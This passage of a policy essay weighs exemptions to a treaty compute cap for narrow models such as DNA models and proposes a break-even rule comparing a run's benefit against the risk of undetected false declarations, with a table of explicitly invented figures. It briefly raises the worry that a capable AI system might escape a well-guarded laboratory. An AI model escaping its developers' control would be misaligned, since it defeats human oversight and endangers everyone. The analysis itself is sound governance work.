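Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that it does matter who builds the system. A company in a race has to keep up with its rivals, whereas a consortium with a monopoly could start with models no more capable than existing ones, enlarge them slowly and stop if it couldn't prove them safe. This addresses the worry about haste, but not the worry that a sufficiently capable system might escape from even a careful and well-guarded laboratory.

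The objection applies less well to narrow systems, because an exemption for them depends on what a developer builds, not on who the developer is. The reader assumes that a run above the cap is equally dangerous whoever carries it out, which is reasonable for general-purpose models. But a DNA model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could be safe while a language model trained with the same compute was not, so a treaty could consistently allow the first and forbid the second. By the same reasoning, the objection would apply to the consortium's later general-purpose work but not to its early scientific work.

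Part of the objection still holds. Once some runs can exceed the cap, every developer has a reason to seek the label that allows it, much as every government would want the consortium's privilege. If a developer's false declaration succeeds, it carries out exactly the run that the reader thinks nobody should. The political point also holds, because "No exceptions, even for cancer" is easier to defend in public than a rule under which officials approve one country's cancer project and stop another's. For a narrow system, then, the strength of the objection depends on how often officials would be deceived and how much harm would follow.

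### A break-even rule

Officials could weigh these against each other with a simple rule, which none of the proposals contains. They should permit a run if

B > f × p × H

where B is the expected benefit of the larger run, f is the chance that the declaration is false, p is the chance that a false declaration passes the check, and H is the expected harm if one does. Multiplying f by p gives the chance of an undetected false declaration.

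B should include only what the larger model adds. The laboratory could train a model with 10^24 FLOP anyway, and published tests of DNA models suggest that such a model would give doctors much of what they wanted. H should likewise include only the harm from the extra compute, since a dishonest developer could also train up to the cap.

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the larger model would bring an extra $200 million in medical benefits. Suppose also that a successful lie would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and that the catastrophe would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion. H is then $100 billion.

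| Invented case | B | f | p | f × p × H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful inspection | $200 million | 1% | 5% | $50 million | Permit |
| Weak inspection | $200 million | 1% | 30% | $300 million | Refuse |
| Weak inspection, plus a test at 10^24 FLOP that catches half of the remaining lies | $200 million | 1% | 15% | $150 million | Permit |
| Careful inspection, but the larger model adds little | $20 million | 1% | 5% | $50 million | Refuse |
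| Careful inspection, but an easy exemption attracts more liars | $200 million | 5% | 5% | $250 million | Refuse |

In the first three cases the break-even value of p is 20%, so the decision depends on whether inspectors can catch more than 80% of false declarations. In the last case the inspection is just as good, but a standing exemption gives developers a reason to prepare false declarations that a rare, discretionary permit might not. A fixed limit for a class might therefore fail the test when a single authorisation would pass it.

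H is by far the most uncertain number. If it were 100 times larger, officials would need to keep the chance of an undetected false declaration below 1 in 50,000, and no current inspection method could show that they had. If H were treated as unlimited, the rule would forbid every run with any chance of deception. The same reasoning would also forbid many runs just below the cap, because nobody knows that those are safe either. The rule is most useful for comparing applications and deciding which checks are worth paying for, since estimates of f and p can improve with experience.

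The answer also depends on whose benefits officials count. Most of the $200 million benefit might go to patients and companies in the laboratory's own country, while the harm would fall on everyone. A rival government acting in good faith would refuse even the carefully inspected run if it expected only $10 million of that benefit. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to share its scientific results with all member states, which would give such a government more reason to agree. A treaty could likewise require the genetics laboratory to share what its model discovers. This would be safer than publishing the model, which anyone could then retrain.
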